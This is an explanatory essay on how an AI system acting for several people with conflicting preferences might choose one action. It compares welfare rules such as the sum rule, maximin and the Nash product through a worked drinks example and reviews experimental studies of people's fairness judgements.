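# Should AI systems that act for many people follow people's own judgements of what is fair?

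## What is the problem when one AI acts for many people?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for several people sometimes has to choose a single action when those people want different things. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that must cook one family dinner for a child who eats only orange food and a parent who is vegan. A teacher who has to pick one field trip for a whole class faces the same problem, because some pupils learn best by moving about, others like verbal challenges, and a few find new places overwhelming. People have opinions about what a fair cook or teacher would do, and engineers could build the robot to follow those opinions. Whether they should is an open question, which Gates and colleagues did not claim to answer when they measured them.

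The problem resembles dividing a cake, which mathematicians and economists have studied for much longer. But a slice that goes to one child is a slice that another child does not get, whereas the whole table eats the same dinner, and a dish that delights the child takes nothing from the parent, who may like it too. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) makes the same distinction between private goods, where each person's benefit depends only on what she receives, and public decisions, which affect everybody. As a result, theorists of division often ask whether anyone would rather have another person's share, but this familiar test of fairness no longer applies when the outcome is shared. In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) imagine Alice, who likes Italian food, and Bob, who prefers Indian, choosing one restaurant. It is hard to say what it would mean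 for Alice to envy Bob, since she would be eating the same food if they changed places.

Dividing goods is a special case of choosing a shared action. Conitzer and colleagues treat each good as a decision with one option per person, where the option "Alice gets it" is worth something to Alice and nothing to anyone else. A general rule for shared actions therefore also covers division. But most experiments on fairness have asked people to divide things, and what people think about dividing fruit may not carry over to choosing a shared dinner or field trip.

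*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier work on fitting robots to people's preferences assumes a single user, and that robots which decide for themselves between competing users remain "largely unexplored". Its example is an assistive robot that takes part in a frailty assessment while the caregiver and the person in care want different things from it.

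### Utilities, judgements and rules

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person, and $u_i(a)$ is the utility of person $i$ if the system takes action $a$. People have disjoint preferences when no available action is best for everyone affected. Whether preferences are disjoint therefore depends on the available actions as much as on the people. If the kitchen has sweet potatoes, for example, there may be a dish that is both the child's and the parent's favourite, and then the robot has no conflict to resolve.

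A fairness judgement is a person's view of what a decision-maker with no stake should choose for others, not what that person wants for herself. The vegan parent may want lentils and still think that a fair cook would make something else. This definition is a little wider than the everyday meaning of "fair". Gates and colleagues asked people which option they would like the decision-maker to choose, rather than which was fair, because the word "fair" tends to make people think of equality and help for the needy, while a question about what should happen also lets them consider the benefit to the group. A related device is the veil of ignorance, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person chooses for a group without knowing which member she will be, so she has a stake but cannot tilt the choice towards herself.

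A welfare rule ranks actions by the utilities they give to everyone affected. Economists usually write such a rule as a "social welfare function", and Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, survey more than a dozen. A handful are enough here:

- The sum rule chooses the action with the largest total utility, $\sum_i u_i(a)$. Some papers call it maxsum or the utilitarian sum.
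- Maximin chooses the action whose worst-off person is best off, which means the largest $\min_i u_i(a)$.
- Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on.
- The Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, chooses the largest $\prod_i (u_i(a) - d_i)$, where $d_i$ is what person $i$ would have without agreement.
- Inequality aversion is a preference for smaller gaps between people's utilities. Gates and colleagues score it by multiplying together each person's share of the total, $\prod_i \frac{u_i(a)}{\sum_j u_j(a)}$, which is highest when the shares are equal.
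- Maximax makes one person, whoever it is, as happy as possible: the largest $\max_i u_i(a)$.

### One drink for two guests

The experiment by Gates and colleagues put people in the place of a hotel manager who serves one drink to a room with two guests. The guests, A and B, have rated how much they enjoy each of four drinks, with higher numbers meaning more enjoyment. In the paper's example, cup 1 gives one guest 3 and the other 4. Another cup gives A 5 and B 8, a third gives A 4 and B 11, and the last gives A 12 and B 2.

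| Cup | Utilities | Sum | Lowest | Product | Product of shares | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 12 | 0.245 | 4 |
| 2 | A 5, B 8 | 13 | 5 | 40 | 0.237 | 8 |
| 3 | A 4, B 11 | 15 | 4 | 44 | 0.196 | 11 |
| 4 | A 12, B 2 | 14 | 2 | 24 | 0.122 | 12 |

Maximin selects cup 2, and so does leximin, since there is no tie to break. The sum rule selects cup 3, as does the Nash product if both guests would have nothing without the drink. Inequality aversion selects cup 1, and maximax selects cup 4. The two product columns are calculated from the paper's numbers. Gates and colleagues built the example so that each cup is the best choice under at least one rule, but in most of the tables they showed to participants, a single cup was the best choice under several rules.

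Cup 1 is an odd winner because cup 2 gives both A and B more. Choosing cup 1 makes both guests worse off for the sake of a smaller gap. An action is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off, so cup 1 is not Pareto optimal. Chen and Hooker (2020) argue more generally in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that equality is a poor stand-in for fairness, because a measure of equality gives no particular priority to those who have least. Redistributing wealth among millionaires can improve such a measure as much as helping the very poor.

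The other three cups are all Pareto optimal, and the guests' interests conflict over which to choose. Going from cup 2 to cup 3 gives A one unit less enjoyment and B three units more. When people cut a cake, the total is fixed, but here it varies (13, 15, 14), so the choice of cup also determines how much enjoyment there will be.

With a second round of drinks, serving two different cups can be better for the guest who ends up with less. Cup 2 served twice gives the guests totals of 10 and 16, while cup 3 followed by cup 4 gives them 16 and 13, even though each of those drinks on its own is worse than cup 2 by the maximin standard. Alice and Bob can also take turns if they see a film after dinner, with one picking the restaurant and the other the film. The hard case is when the system acts only once or nobody can count on a next time.

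### From the sum rule to maximin

Several of these rules belong to one family. Take a number $\alpha \geq 0$ and choose the action that maximises

$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_i \log u_i .$$

The number $\alpha$ is the inequality-aversion parameter. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) traces the family to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used it to rank income distributions.

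At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is the plain sum. At $\alpha = 1$ it would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it. The logarithm comes from the formula's behaviour near $\alpha = 1$. Replacing $u^{1-\alpha}$ by $u^{1-\alpha} - 1$ shifts every action's score by the same amount, so it changes no ranking, and *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) gives $\log u$ as the limit of $(u^{1-\alpha}-1)/(1-\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so $\alpha = 1$ is the Nash product with every $d_i$ at zero. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the smallest utility increasingly determines the ranking, which approaches maximin. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) proves a slightly stronger result for its setting, that past some finite degree of inequality aversion the best action is already the leximin one.

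In the 2020 paper, Chen and Hooker interpret $\alpha$ as an exchange rate. If the worse-off person $i$ gains one unit, the better-off person $j$ can lose $(u_j/u_i)^\alpha$ units before welfare falls. At cup 3 the ratio is 11 to 4, so for each unit A gains, B can lose 1 unit if $\alpha = 0$, 2.75 if $\alpha = 1$, and about 7.6 if $\alpha = 2$. (These rates apply to small changes, and they fall as the gap closes.) Moving from cup 3 to cup 2 gives A one more unit and B three fewer. This lowers welfare under the sum rule and, slightly, under the Nash product, which falls from 44 to 40. At $\alpha = 2$ the move raises welfare, from $-(1/4 + 1/11) \approx -0.341$ to $-(1/5 + 1/8) = -0.325$. The two cups are tied at $\alpha \approx 1.48$, where $4^{-0.48} + 11^{-0.48}$ and $5^{-0.48} + 8^{-0.48}$ are both about 0.830. This value of $\alpha$ is calculated from the drinks example, and none of these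 papers reports it.

No value of $\alpha$ leads to cup 1. Every member of the family counts each person's utility in favour of an action, so an action that is worse for everybody is never chosen. This literature uses "inequality aversion" to mean either a dislike of gaps as such or a priority for people who have less, and only the dislike of gaps could justify choosing cup 1.

The family also extends in the other direction, past the sum rule and towards maximax. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) write the family as a power mean with exponent $p = 1-\alpha$ and let $p$ rise above 1. They include maximax but remark that it largely represents unfairness. In the drinks example, cup 4 overtakes cup 3 at about $p = 1.51$ (again calculated from the example).

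So a person who thinks the manager should serve cup 2 has an $\alpha$ above roughly 1.5, if her view fits the family at all. Chen and Hooker complain that $\alpha$ has no apparent meaning outside the formula and that nobody can tell what value suits a given case. People's judgements about concrete cases could help by supplying the value, but that leaves open whether those judgements have the authority to do so.

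### Why knowing everyone's preferences is not enough

Knowing exactly what each family member wants isn't enough for the robot to decide what to cook. In the drinks example, the manager knows what each person wants but still has four cups to choose from. Pareto optimality rules out cup 1 but doesn't determine which of the other three to choose.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe this as the usual situation in welfare economics. The first task is to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The second is to choose among such outcomes, which requires a value judgement. An engineer who treats everyone alike and takes the average is still making that judgement, because equal weights are a choice that commits the system to the sum rule.

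The sum is still the usual default. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), which studies an AI agent with several principals (the people it acts for), measures overall benefit by adding up their payoffs, and allows some principals to be given priority by weighting those payoffs. If A's utility has weight $w$ and B's has weight 1, cup 3 wins when $w$ is below 1.125 and cup 4 wins when it is above, so giving A modestly more weight can take B from the best drink on the table to the worst. No value of $w$ makes cup 2 win, so a designer who thought cup 2 was the right answer would need a different kind of rule.

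The choice of cup can also depend on the scale each guest uses to report enjoyment. Suppose B had reported the same enjoyment on a scale half as long, halving all of B's figures. The totals of cups 2, 3 and 4 become 9, 9.5 and 13, so the sum rule selects cup 4 instead of cup 3. Maximin now ties cups 2 and 3, since the worse-off guest gets 4 from either, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of cup 3. The Nash product still selects cup 3, because halving one person's figures halves every product. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives this contrast as a reason to use the Nash product where the scales of different people's payoffs are not comparable.

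The Nash product has a weakness too, because its result depends on the fallback $d_i$. If A has brought a drink worth 2 to her, the products for cups 2, 3 and 4 become 24, 22 and 20, and cup 2 wins. If her own drink is worth 3, the products become 16, 11 and 18, and cup 4 wins. Chen and Hooker note that an unfair starting point could lead to an unfair result in this way.

Letting the guests vote would not solve the manager's problem. With two guests, A votes for cup 4, B votes for cup 3, and the vote is tied. Larger groups can get a result out of a vote, but somebody has to choose the voting method, and that involves choosing a welfare rule. Armstrong and Mattei study which method gives the highest expected welfare when voters report only rankings, and the answer depends on the welfare rule. For the sum rule, the points for each rank should follow the average utility of an option at that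 rank. For the Nash product, they should follow the average logarithm of that utility. At the maximin end, the best scoring method is one in which each voter marks down only her last choice, and at the maximax end it is plurality voting.

### Evidence, constraint or objective

If the preferences don't settle the matter, perhaps people's judgements about the right choice do. Participants in the study by Gates and colleagues mostly chose as maximin would, so a manager who followed their judgements would serve cup 2. Gates and colleagues are cautious about this result. They write that it is "not clear" that decision-makers should automatically match people's intuitions about group decisions, and they leave whether we would want them to for future work.

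"Match" can mean several things, and the case for matching depends a good deal on which one is meant. Suppose most people would serve cup 2.

A designer can treat the judgement as evidence and weigh it with other reasons. She notes that people favour cup 2, but also that cup 3 produces two more units in total and leaves A only one unit worse off. She may choose either cup, and would presumably choose cup 3 if it were better by a wide enough margin. A machine can weigh reasons this way too. In Civit and colleagues' framework, each argument for or against an action starts with a score between 0 and 1. Supporting arguments raise the score, attacking arguments lower it, and the robot acts on the arguments that survive. They use the framework for the caregiver's and the patient's own reasons, but a fairness judgement could be added as another argument.

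When the judgement is used as a constraint, it rules out some actions but doesn't settle the choice among the rest. If people agree that nobody should end up below 3, cup 4 is ruled out, and a system that follows the sum rule within that limit serves cup 3. If the floor is 5, only cup 2 is left. Chen and Hooker's 2022 paper describes two ways to build a requirement to give certain applicants reasonable priority into a bank's lending system. The requirement can limit the permissible decisions, as a constraint, or it can be part of the quantity that the system maximises.

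That alternative is to use people's judgements as an objective. Engineers do this through value learning. They infer what an AI system should pursue from people's choices, ratings or statements, then have the system maximise what they inferred. The system serves cup 2 and also applies the learned rule to menus that no participant saw. In their first experiment, Gates and colleagues showed people drinks for two guests. All utilities were positive, and no drink's utilities for the two guests added up to more than 16. A system that had learned pure maximin from those answers would prefer an outcome of 5 and 8 to one of 4 and 80.

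Using people's judgements of fairness as constraints on an AI system needs more justification than using them as evidence, and using them as the system's objective needs more still. A judgement can count as evidence if it is connected, even loosely, with what makes a choice right, and other reasons can override it when it is mistaken. A mistaken constraint can prevent whatever good the excluded actions would have done. An objective has to be good enough in every situation the system will meet, because a system that maximises it has no other reason to weigh against it.

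## What do people say a fair decision-maker should do?

Most people who choose for others, with nothing at stake for themselves, favour whoever would end up worst off. This was the main finding of the drinks experiment by Gates and colleagues, and it held whether a human or a robot was serving. How widely the finding applies depends a lot on which drinks participants had to choose between.

### Twenty tables of drinks

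Gates and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ended up with 33 to 36 people in each version of the experiment. Each person saw 20 tables like the one in the drinks example, one at a time. For each one, they picked a drink and wrote down why.

In the basic version the participant was the hotel manager. In three other versions the manager was a robot, and the participant said which drink the robot should serve. One of these described the guests as friends, and another described them as strangers. In the last version the participant was one of the two guests but did not know which, so she chose behind a veil of ignorance.

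Gates and colleagues needed a mix of tables because the rules overlap. A drink that is good for the worse-off guest usually also has a small gap, and a drink that makes one guest very happy usually has a large total. In four of the tables, each drink was the best choice under a different rule, as with cups 1 to 4. In another four, every drink had the same total. In four more, every drink left the worse-off guest with the same utility, and the last eight tables were random. Even with this mix, participants who played the human manager did much better than random choice on maximin, the sum rule and inequality aversion, and did best on maximin. To separate the rules, Gates and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each person a weight for each of four rules, and took the rule with the largest weight as the one that best described that person.

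| Version | People | Maximin | Sum rule | Maximax | Inequality aversion | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% | 72.9% |
| Robot manager | 35 | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% | 66.4% |
| Robot, guests are friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 71.3% |
| Robot, guests are strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% | 64.6% |
| Participant is one of the guests | 33 | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% | 59.5% |

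The 83% in the top row is a share of people, not of choices. A person counts towards it if maximin describes their choices better than the other three rules do, even if they depart from maximin on several tables. The last column better shows how closely people's choices matched the model. Gates and colleagues averaged the weights from half of the participants on half of the tables, then used the average to predict what the other participants chose on the remaining tables. With a human manager, the predictions were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That is good for a model with four ingredients, but it still gets more than a quarter of the choices wrong.

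The drop from 83% to 63% when a robot takes over is weak evidence of a difference between human and robot managers. The share is back at 83% when the robot serves friends, and it is about 72% across the three robot versions together (75 of 104 people, going by the published percentages). With samples this small, the 11-point gap between 72% and 83% could easily be chance. Gates and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions, and that seems right for the comparison between human and robot managers.

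### Choosing without knowing which guest one is

The difference in the bottom row is harder to attribute to chance. About 16 of the 33 participants behind the veil fit maximin best, compared with 30 of the 36 who played the manager, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Gates and colleagues' significance test, which pooled all five versions, did not detect this difference (p = 0.88), but it compared total scores under each rule, not how many people followed each rule. They do discuss the shift at some length.

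People trying to protect themselves would have moved the other way. Someone who might be the unlucky guest has a reason to make sure that guest does well, which is roughly how Rawls got from the veil of ignorance to maximin. The economist John Harsanyi used the same device to argue for the sum rule. If a participant is equally likely to be either guest, her expected enjoyment of a drink is half the two guests' combined enjoyment of it. In the drinks example, she can expect 6.5 from cup 2, 7.5 from cup 3 and 7 from cup 4, so if she just wants the best average result for herself, she asks for cup 3. If she likes a gamble, she may ask for cup 4 and hope for the 12, which would explain why maximax gained even more followers than the sum rule.

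Participants' written reasons fit this reading. People who played the manager tended to use words like "fair", "balanced" or "equal". Behind the veil, one person wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy", while another wrote that they had made "the safest choice". These are opposite attitudes to risk, and the prediction results also suggest that people behind the veil had less in common with each other than those who played the manager. Behind the veil, the model predicted 78.2% of choices correctly when it used a participant's own weights, but only 59.5% when it used weights averaged from other people. For the human manager, the two figures were close, at 75.4% and 72.9%.

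So people's choices behind the veil seem to reflect, at least in part, how they feel about gambling with their own drink, which is different from a judgement about fairness. But nobody received anything that depended on the choice, and Gates and colleagues suspect that real stakes would have made people more cautious.

### Serving the same guests again

A household robot cooks every evening, so it matters whether people want each dinner to be fair or only the dinners taken together. In the drinks example, a manager who applies maximin to each round serves cup 2 twice, while one who applies it to the totals serves cup 3 and then cup 4.

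Gates and colleagues gave 24 new participants every table twice and another 21 every table three times, explaining that the guests had finished their drinks and the manager could put out another. Participants could scroll back and change earlier answers. Gates and colleagues then analysed the answers first as if each round were a separate decision, and then as one decision about the total each guest would receive.

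Maximin describes participants' choices much better when it is applied to each guest's total across rounds than to single rounds. With two rounds, it best described 87% of participants when applied to totals, but only 58% on the first drink and 46% on the second. With three rounds, the figure was 71% for totals and between 38% and 62% for single drinks. Participants seem to have kept track of how each guest was doing overall and used later drinks to make up for earlier ones. They did not simply alternate between the guests' favourites, which Gates and colleagues had thought they might.

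The model wasn't very good at predicting people's choices. Two rounds of four drinks allow 10 combinations, and the model predicted the right one 39.3% of the time. Three rounds allow 20, and it was right only 10.9% of the time, about twice as often as guessing. People may have wanted something other than maximin over the totals, or they may have wanted that but lost track of the sums.

To separate these explanations, Gates and colleagues ran a third experiment in which they did the adding for people. They turned the combined drinks into single options, so that each table had six pairs of totals to choose from, and showed them to 60 more participants. Maximin now best described 90% of those who saw two-round totals and 83% of those who saw three-round totals. The predictions were right 71.6% and 60.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. This suggests that participants in the second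 experiment had struggled mostly with the adding. People's judgements therefore recommend that the robot choose a different sequence of dinners, rather than cook the least bad dinner every night, if that would leave the worse-off person happier over the week.

### What the drinks leave open

Gates and colleagues list several limits. There were only two guests. They expect the result to hold for three but do not know whether it holds for larger groups, where the numbers become hard to think about and people may use another shortcut. All utilities in the tables were positive, so nobody lost anything. Neither guest needed the drink more or had done more to earn it than the other.

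The choices were also close by design. Gates and colleagues say that it is difficult to choose between 4 and 8 for the two guests and 5 for each, and their tables use similar numbers. They propose more extreme comparisons, such as 4 and 80 against 4 and 4, where they expect everyone to choose 4 and 80. That pair would test inequality aversion but not maximin, because the worse-off guest gets 4 either way. Offering 5 and 5 against 4 and 80 would test maximin, but it's hard to believe that 83% of people would still choose 5 and 5.

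The four rules also did not include the Nash product, so anyone who followed it would have been counted as following another rule. On many of the tables, people's choices could not have shown that they were following it anyway. If every drink has the same total, then with two guests the most even drink is the best one under maximin, inequality aversion and the Nash product. If every drink leaves the worse-off guest with the same utility, maximin ranks all the drinks equally, and the Nash product favours the drink with the largest total, as the sum rule does. Maximin and the Nash product could therefore recommend clearly different drinks on at most 12 of the 20 tables.

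### Three groups and a health department

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested the Nash product against the sum rule. They call the Nash product a "contractualist" rule, meaning one that models what the parties could agree on. They regard the sum rule as the default that AI and several other fields use without reflection.

Participants read that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and had to say which was the best compromise. The proposals differed in how much they would help each of three groups of 33 people. Depending on the version, they would shorten the wait for an appointment, shorten the journey, make visits cheaper or lengthen people's lives. In one scenario, the first proposal cuts the cost of a visit by 51 dollars for one group and by 1 dollar for each of the others, written as (51, 1, 1). The second offers (1, 101, 101) and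 the third (51, 51, 51). The second proposal is best under the sum rule, with a total of 203 against 153 for the third. The third is best under the Nash product, with 132,651 against 10,201 for the second.

All outcomes in this "focused" set of scenarios were 1, 51 or 101. Moore and colleagues sampled 18 scenarios in which the two rules lead to different proposals, put each into the four contexts and collected three answers to every version, for a total of 216. They did this once with numbers only and three more times with charts. Some participants saw bars whose combined area matches the sum, some saw three-dimensional boxes whose volume matches the product, and some saw both.

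When people saw only numbers, 116 of the 216 answers (54%) were for the Nash option and 37 (17%) were for the sum option. The other 63 were for the remaining proposal, which is not the best option under either rule. When people saw charts, the Nash option got between 145 and 165 answers and the sum option between 24 and 38. So even people who saw only the bars, which illustrate the sum rule, mostly chose other options over the sum option.

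Moore and colleagues also included scenarios in which the two rules agree, to check that people understood the task. With charts, participants gave the agreed answer 85 to 100 times out of 132. Without charts, they gave it only 56 times, or 42%, when guessing would produce 33%. People shown only numbers were therefore more likely to pick the Nash option when the two rules disagreed than when they agreed. This is a bit odd, because one would expect the reverse if they had been estimating products. A simpler explanation is that the Nash option is very easy to spot in the cases where the rules disagree.

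### Ten possible outcomes

At first sight the two studies conflict. People follow maximin in one and the Nash product in the other, and these rules serve different cups in the drinks example. But the focused set cannot tell the two rules apart. The groups are the same size, so it makes no difference to either rule which group gets what, and with only three possible numbers there are just ten outcomes to rank. Here they are in leximin order, from worst to best:

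| Outcome for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 51 | 53 | 51 |
| 1, 1, 101 | 103 | 101 |
| 1, 51, 51 | 103 | 2,601 |
| 1, 51, 101 | 153 | 5,151 |
| 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |
| 51, 51, 101 | 203 | 262,701 |
| 51, 101, 101 | 253 | 520,251 |
| 101, 101, 101 | 303 | 1,030,301 |

The product rises at every step, so the Nash product ranks all ten outcomes exactly as leximin does. The sum is tied at some steps and falls only once, from (1, 101, 101) to (51, 51, 51). So whenever the sum rule and the Nash product strictly disagree in this set, they disagree about that pair (with the groups in some order), and the third proposal plays no part in the disagreement.

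Someone who picks (51, 51, 51) could be maximising the product, protecting the worst-off group, or just choosing three equal numbers because she likes how they look. Moore and colleagues don't assume that people multiply in their heads, and they leave open what people do instead. Their focused set shows that people reject the sum rule when it would leave one group with almost nothing, but not that people prefer a contractualist rule to maximin.

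The two studies can be compared using the inequality-aversion parameter $\alpha$, which is 0 for the sum rule and 1 for the Nash product, and approaches maximin as it increases. Anyone with $\alpha$ above about 0.47 prefers (51, 51, 51) to (1, 101, 101). (This threshold is calculated from the outcomes and does not appear in the paper.) Serving cup 2 requires an $\alpha$ above roughly 1.5. A person with $\alpha = 2$ would make both choices, so the results from the focused set and the drinks experiment are compatible.

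### Where maximin and the Nash product come apart

Moore and colleagues also ran a "random" set, in which outcomes could be any whole number from 1 to 101, and they report the same preference for the Nash product over the sum rule. In their supplement, they also report a strong preference for the Nash product over maximin in both sets.

In the focused set, that comparison is not evidence against leximin. Plain maximin can differ from the Nash product there only when several proposals tie on the worst-off group's outcome, and leximin breaks such ties the same way the Nash product does. In the random set, leximin and the Nash product can disagree. For example, in an invented pair of proposals within that set's range, (30, 80, 80) and (35, 40, 40), leximin favours the second because the worst-off group gets 5 more. The Nash product favours the first, and most people probably would too.

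But the sum rule favours (30, 80, 80) too. Moore and colleagues selected their scenarios by whether the sum rule and the Nash product agree, and where they do, anyone who chooses the Nash option over the maximin option is also choosing the sum option. To find out whether people want the Nash product in particular, an experimenter would need scenarios in which the three rules each pick a different option. Given (5, 95, 95), (40, 60, 70) and (45, 46, 47), for instance, the sum rule picks the first, the Nash product the second and maximin the third. Some of the random scenarios may have this form, but the reported comparisons cover only two rules at a time.

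It's still reasonable to take the random set as evidence that people don't choose the maximin option when it lowers the total too much. That fits what Gates and colleagues expect from more extreme trade-offs, and one person could easily choose as maximin would in some cases and not in others. Someone with $\alpha = 4$ gives both guests 5 rather than giving them 4 and 8, as a follower of maximin would. She also picks (30, 80, 80) over (35, 40, 40), which a follower of maximin would not. Protecting the worst-off lowers the total by two units in the first case and by 75 in the second.

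Other experiments also suggest that people's concern for the worst-off is limited. Moore and colleagues cite work by Bruner in which participants comparing distributions of resources preferred the largest total to the highest minimum. Gates and colleagues cite an experiment by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) in which participants behind a veil of ignorance wanted to maximise average income as long as nobody fell below a floor. A floor would explain much of what Moore and colleagues saw, since (1, 101, 101) leaves one group at the lowest outcome on offer. It would also explain cup 2, but only if people set the floor at 5, and nothing in that table gives a reason to expect 5 in advance.

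The best guess from these two studies is a rule somewhere between the Nash product and maximin. However, one study covers only two guests and small numbers, and the other does not clearly distinguish the Nash product from similar rules. The finding that 83% of participants followed maximin comes from the narrow range of trade-offs in which people were most willing to follow it, so a designer who built in pure maximin because of that figure would be extrapolating.

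### How often the rules disagree

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how often the rules lead to different actions. Moore and colleagues found that the sum rule and the Nash product do so in 162 (0.8%) of the 19,657 scenarios that can be built from the outcomes 1, 51 and 101. When outcomes range freely from 1 to 101, the two rules lead to different actions in about 17% of scenarios.

Moore and colleagues then looked at three existing datasets. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas and the values that bear on each one. They disagreed in 89 of 12,600 comparisons from the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and in 3 of 291 from NLPositionality, which has people from different demographic groups rate how acceptable various acts are.

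Moore and colleagues call these figures ballparks, and there is reason to think some are too low. None of these collections comes with utilities, so Moore and colleagues had to construct them, and in their examples from Value Kaleidoscope and the Moral Machine all the numbers lie between 1 and 2. When nobody can get more than twice what anybody else gets, the option with the highest product will rarely differ from the one with the highest sum. The focused set allows one group to get 101 times as much as another, but its rate is low because many of its scenarios contain a proposal that is best under both rules. The counts also leave out maximin, which is further from the sum rule than the Nash product is and so presumably conflicts with it more often. Even at a rate of 1%, a system that makes millions of decisions will meet many conflicts.

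### Equality that costs everyone

One finding is inconsistent with every value of $\alpha$. In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) gave economics and law students problems about distributing goods that cannot be split. The students acted as impartial arbiters and gained nothing themselves. In one problem, which Gates and colleagues describe, they had four items to distribute among three people. One distribution would have given the three utilities of 48, 60 and 52. The students preferred one that gave each person 45.

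This leaves everyone worse off, one person by 15. The sum rule, the Nash product and maximin all rank (48, 60, 52) higher, for the same reason that none of them ever selects cup 1. In another problem the students left the last item unallocated, so two people ended up with 49 and 48 when they could have had 49 and 53. Wasting the item only kept the gap between them at 1 instead of 4.

There's fairly good evidence that people don't usually judge like this. Some of the drinks tables included an option like cup 1, with a small gap and little for anyone, but inequality aversion best described at most 6% of participants in any version of the first experiment. If people did judge like this, a machine that followed their judgements would sometimes choose to make everyone worse off.

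Moore and colleagues also compared the Nash product with a rule that adds up utilities and subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups, varying the penalty's weight from nothing to everything. Whenever the two rules recommended different proposals, participants preferred the Nash option. With a heavy penalty, the disagreements in the focused set are always about wasteful equality. For example, the penalised rule might favour (51, 51, 51) over (51, 51, 101) because the extra 50 for one group widens the gaps, whereas participants preferred to give that group the extra 50. The evidence for the heaviest penalties is thin, with only 72 to 96 answers for each, all from people who saw the bar charts.

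Gates and colleagues point out that, in the problem with the withheld item, the students may have cared about how many items each person got as well as about utilities. The number of items is more visible when sharing out goods than when serving one drink to a room. The other explanation is that the problem was difficult. The students had to build a distribution themselves by adding up the values of four items across three people, and 45 for each person looks like a good place to stop. Some of them may never have found (48, 60, 52).

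People seem to attend to how well off everyone ends up, even when they are dividing things. In Herreiner and Puppe's *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, participants bargained freely over goods, which let the experimenters compare two standards: whether anyone would prefer another person's bundle, and how people's well-being compared. The comparison of well-being played the dominant role. A robot choosing one dinner for a family can't use the first standard, because everyone gets the same meal, but it can still compare how well off everyone ends up.

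Gates and colleagues suggest testing whether people would knowingly choose 45 each by showing them (45, 45, 45) and (48, 60, 52) side by side and asking them to pick one. If most still chose the equal outcome, wasteful equality would be part of what people consider fair, not just an arithmetic mistake.

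## How stable are these judgements?

Most people in the drinks experiment would serve cup 2. Before relying on that result, a designer would want to know whether the same people would make the same choice a week later, if the drinks were medicines, or if the manager could toss a coin. Researchers have varied most of these conditions, though usually in problems about fruit, kidneys or self-driving cars, and some of the changes reduce a large majority to a minority.

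### Fruit for health and fruit for pleasure

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked young men and women how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two people, Jones and Smith. In one version, Jones and Smith value the fruit only for a vitamin it contains. Jones absorbs 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith absorbs 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

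The sum rule gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, so Jones gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600. Maximin moves four of the grapefruit to Smith, which leaves both with 800. Respondents chose from five divisions, including these two, and 82% picked the maximin division while 2% picked the sum-rule division.

In another version, the fruit is for pleasure. Jones likes grapefruit very much and would pay up to a dollar a pound for it, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. If willingness to pay measures utility, the numbers are the same as before, so every welfare rule recommends the same division. But only 28% of respondents now chose the maximin division, and 35% chose the sum-rule division.

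Yaari and Bar-Hillel also lowered the benefit that Smith gets from each fruit. Each version went to a different group of people.

| What the fruit is for | Smith's benefit per fruit (Jones: 100 per grapefruit) | People | Maximin | Sum rule | Other divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Pleasure | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Vitamins | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% | 15% |
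| Pleasure | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Vitamins | 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 12% | 50% |

The inequality-aversion parameter $\alpha$ shows roughly how far apart these answers are. When Smith's benefit is 20, a person who follows the $\alpha$ family picks the maximin division only if her $\alpha$ is above about 7.2, and the sum-rule division only if it is below about 1.3. (These thresholds are calculated from the numbers in the fruit problem, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel do not report them.) So 82% of people chose as if $\alpha$ were above 7 when the fruit was for health, and 47% chose as if it were below 1.3 when the fruit was for pleasure. The sum-rule division also maximizes the Nash product if both men would otherwise have nothing, so some of the 47% may have had the Nash product in mind.

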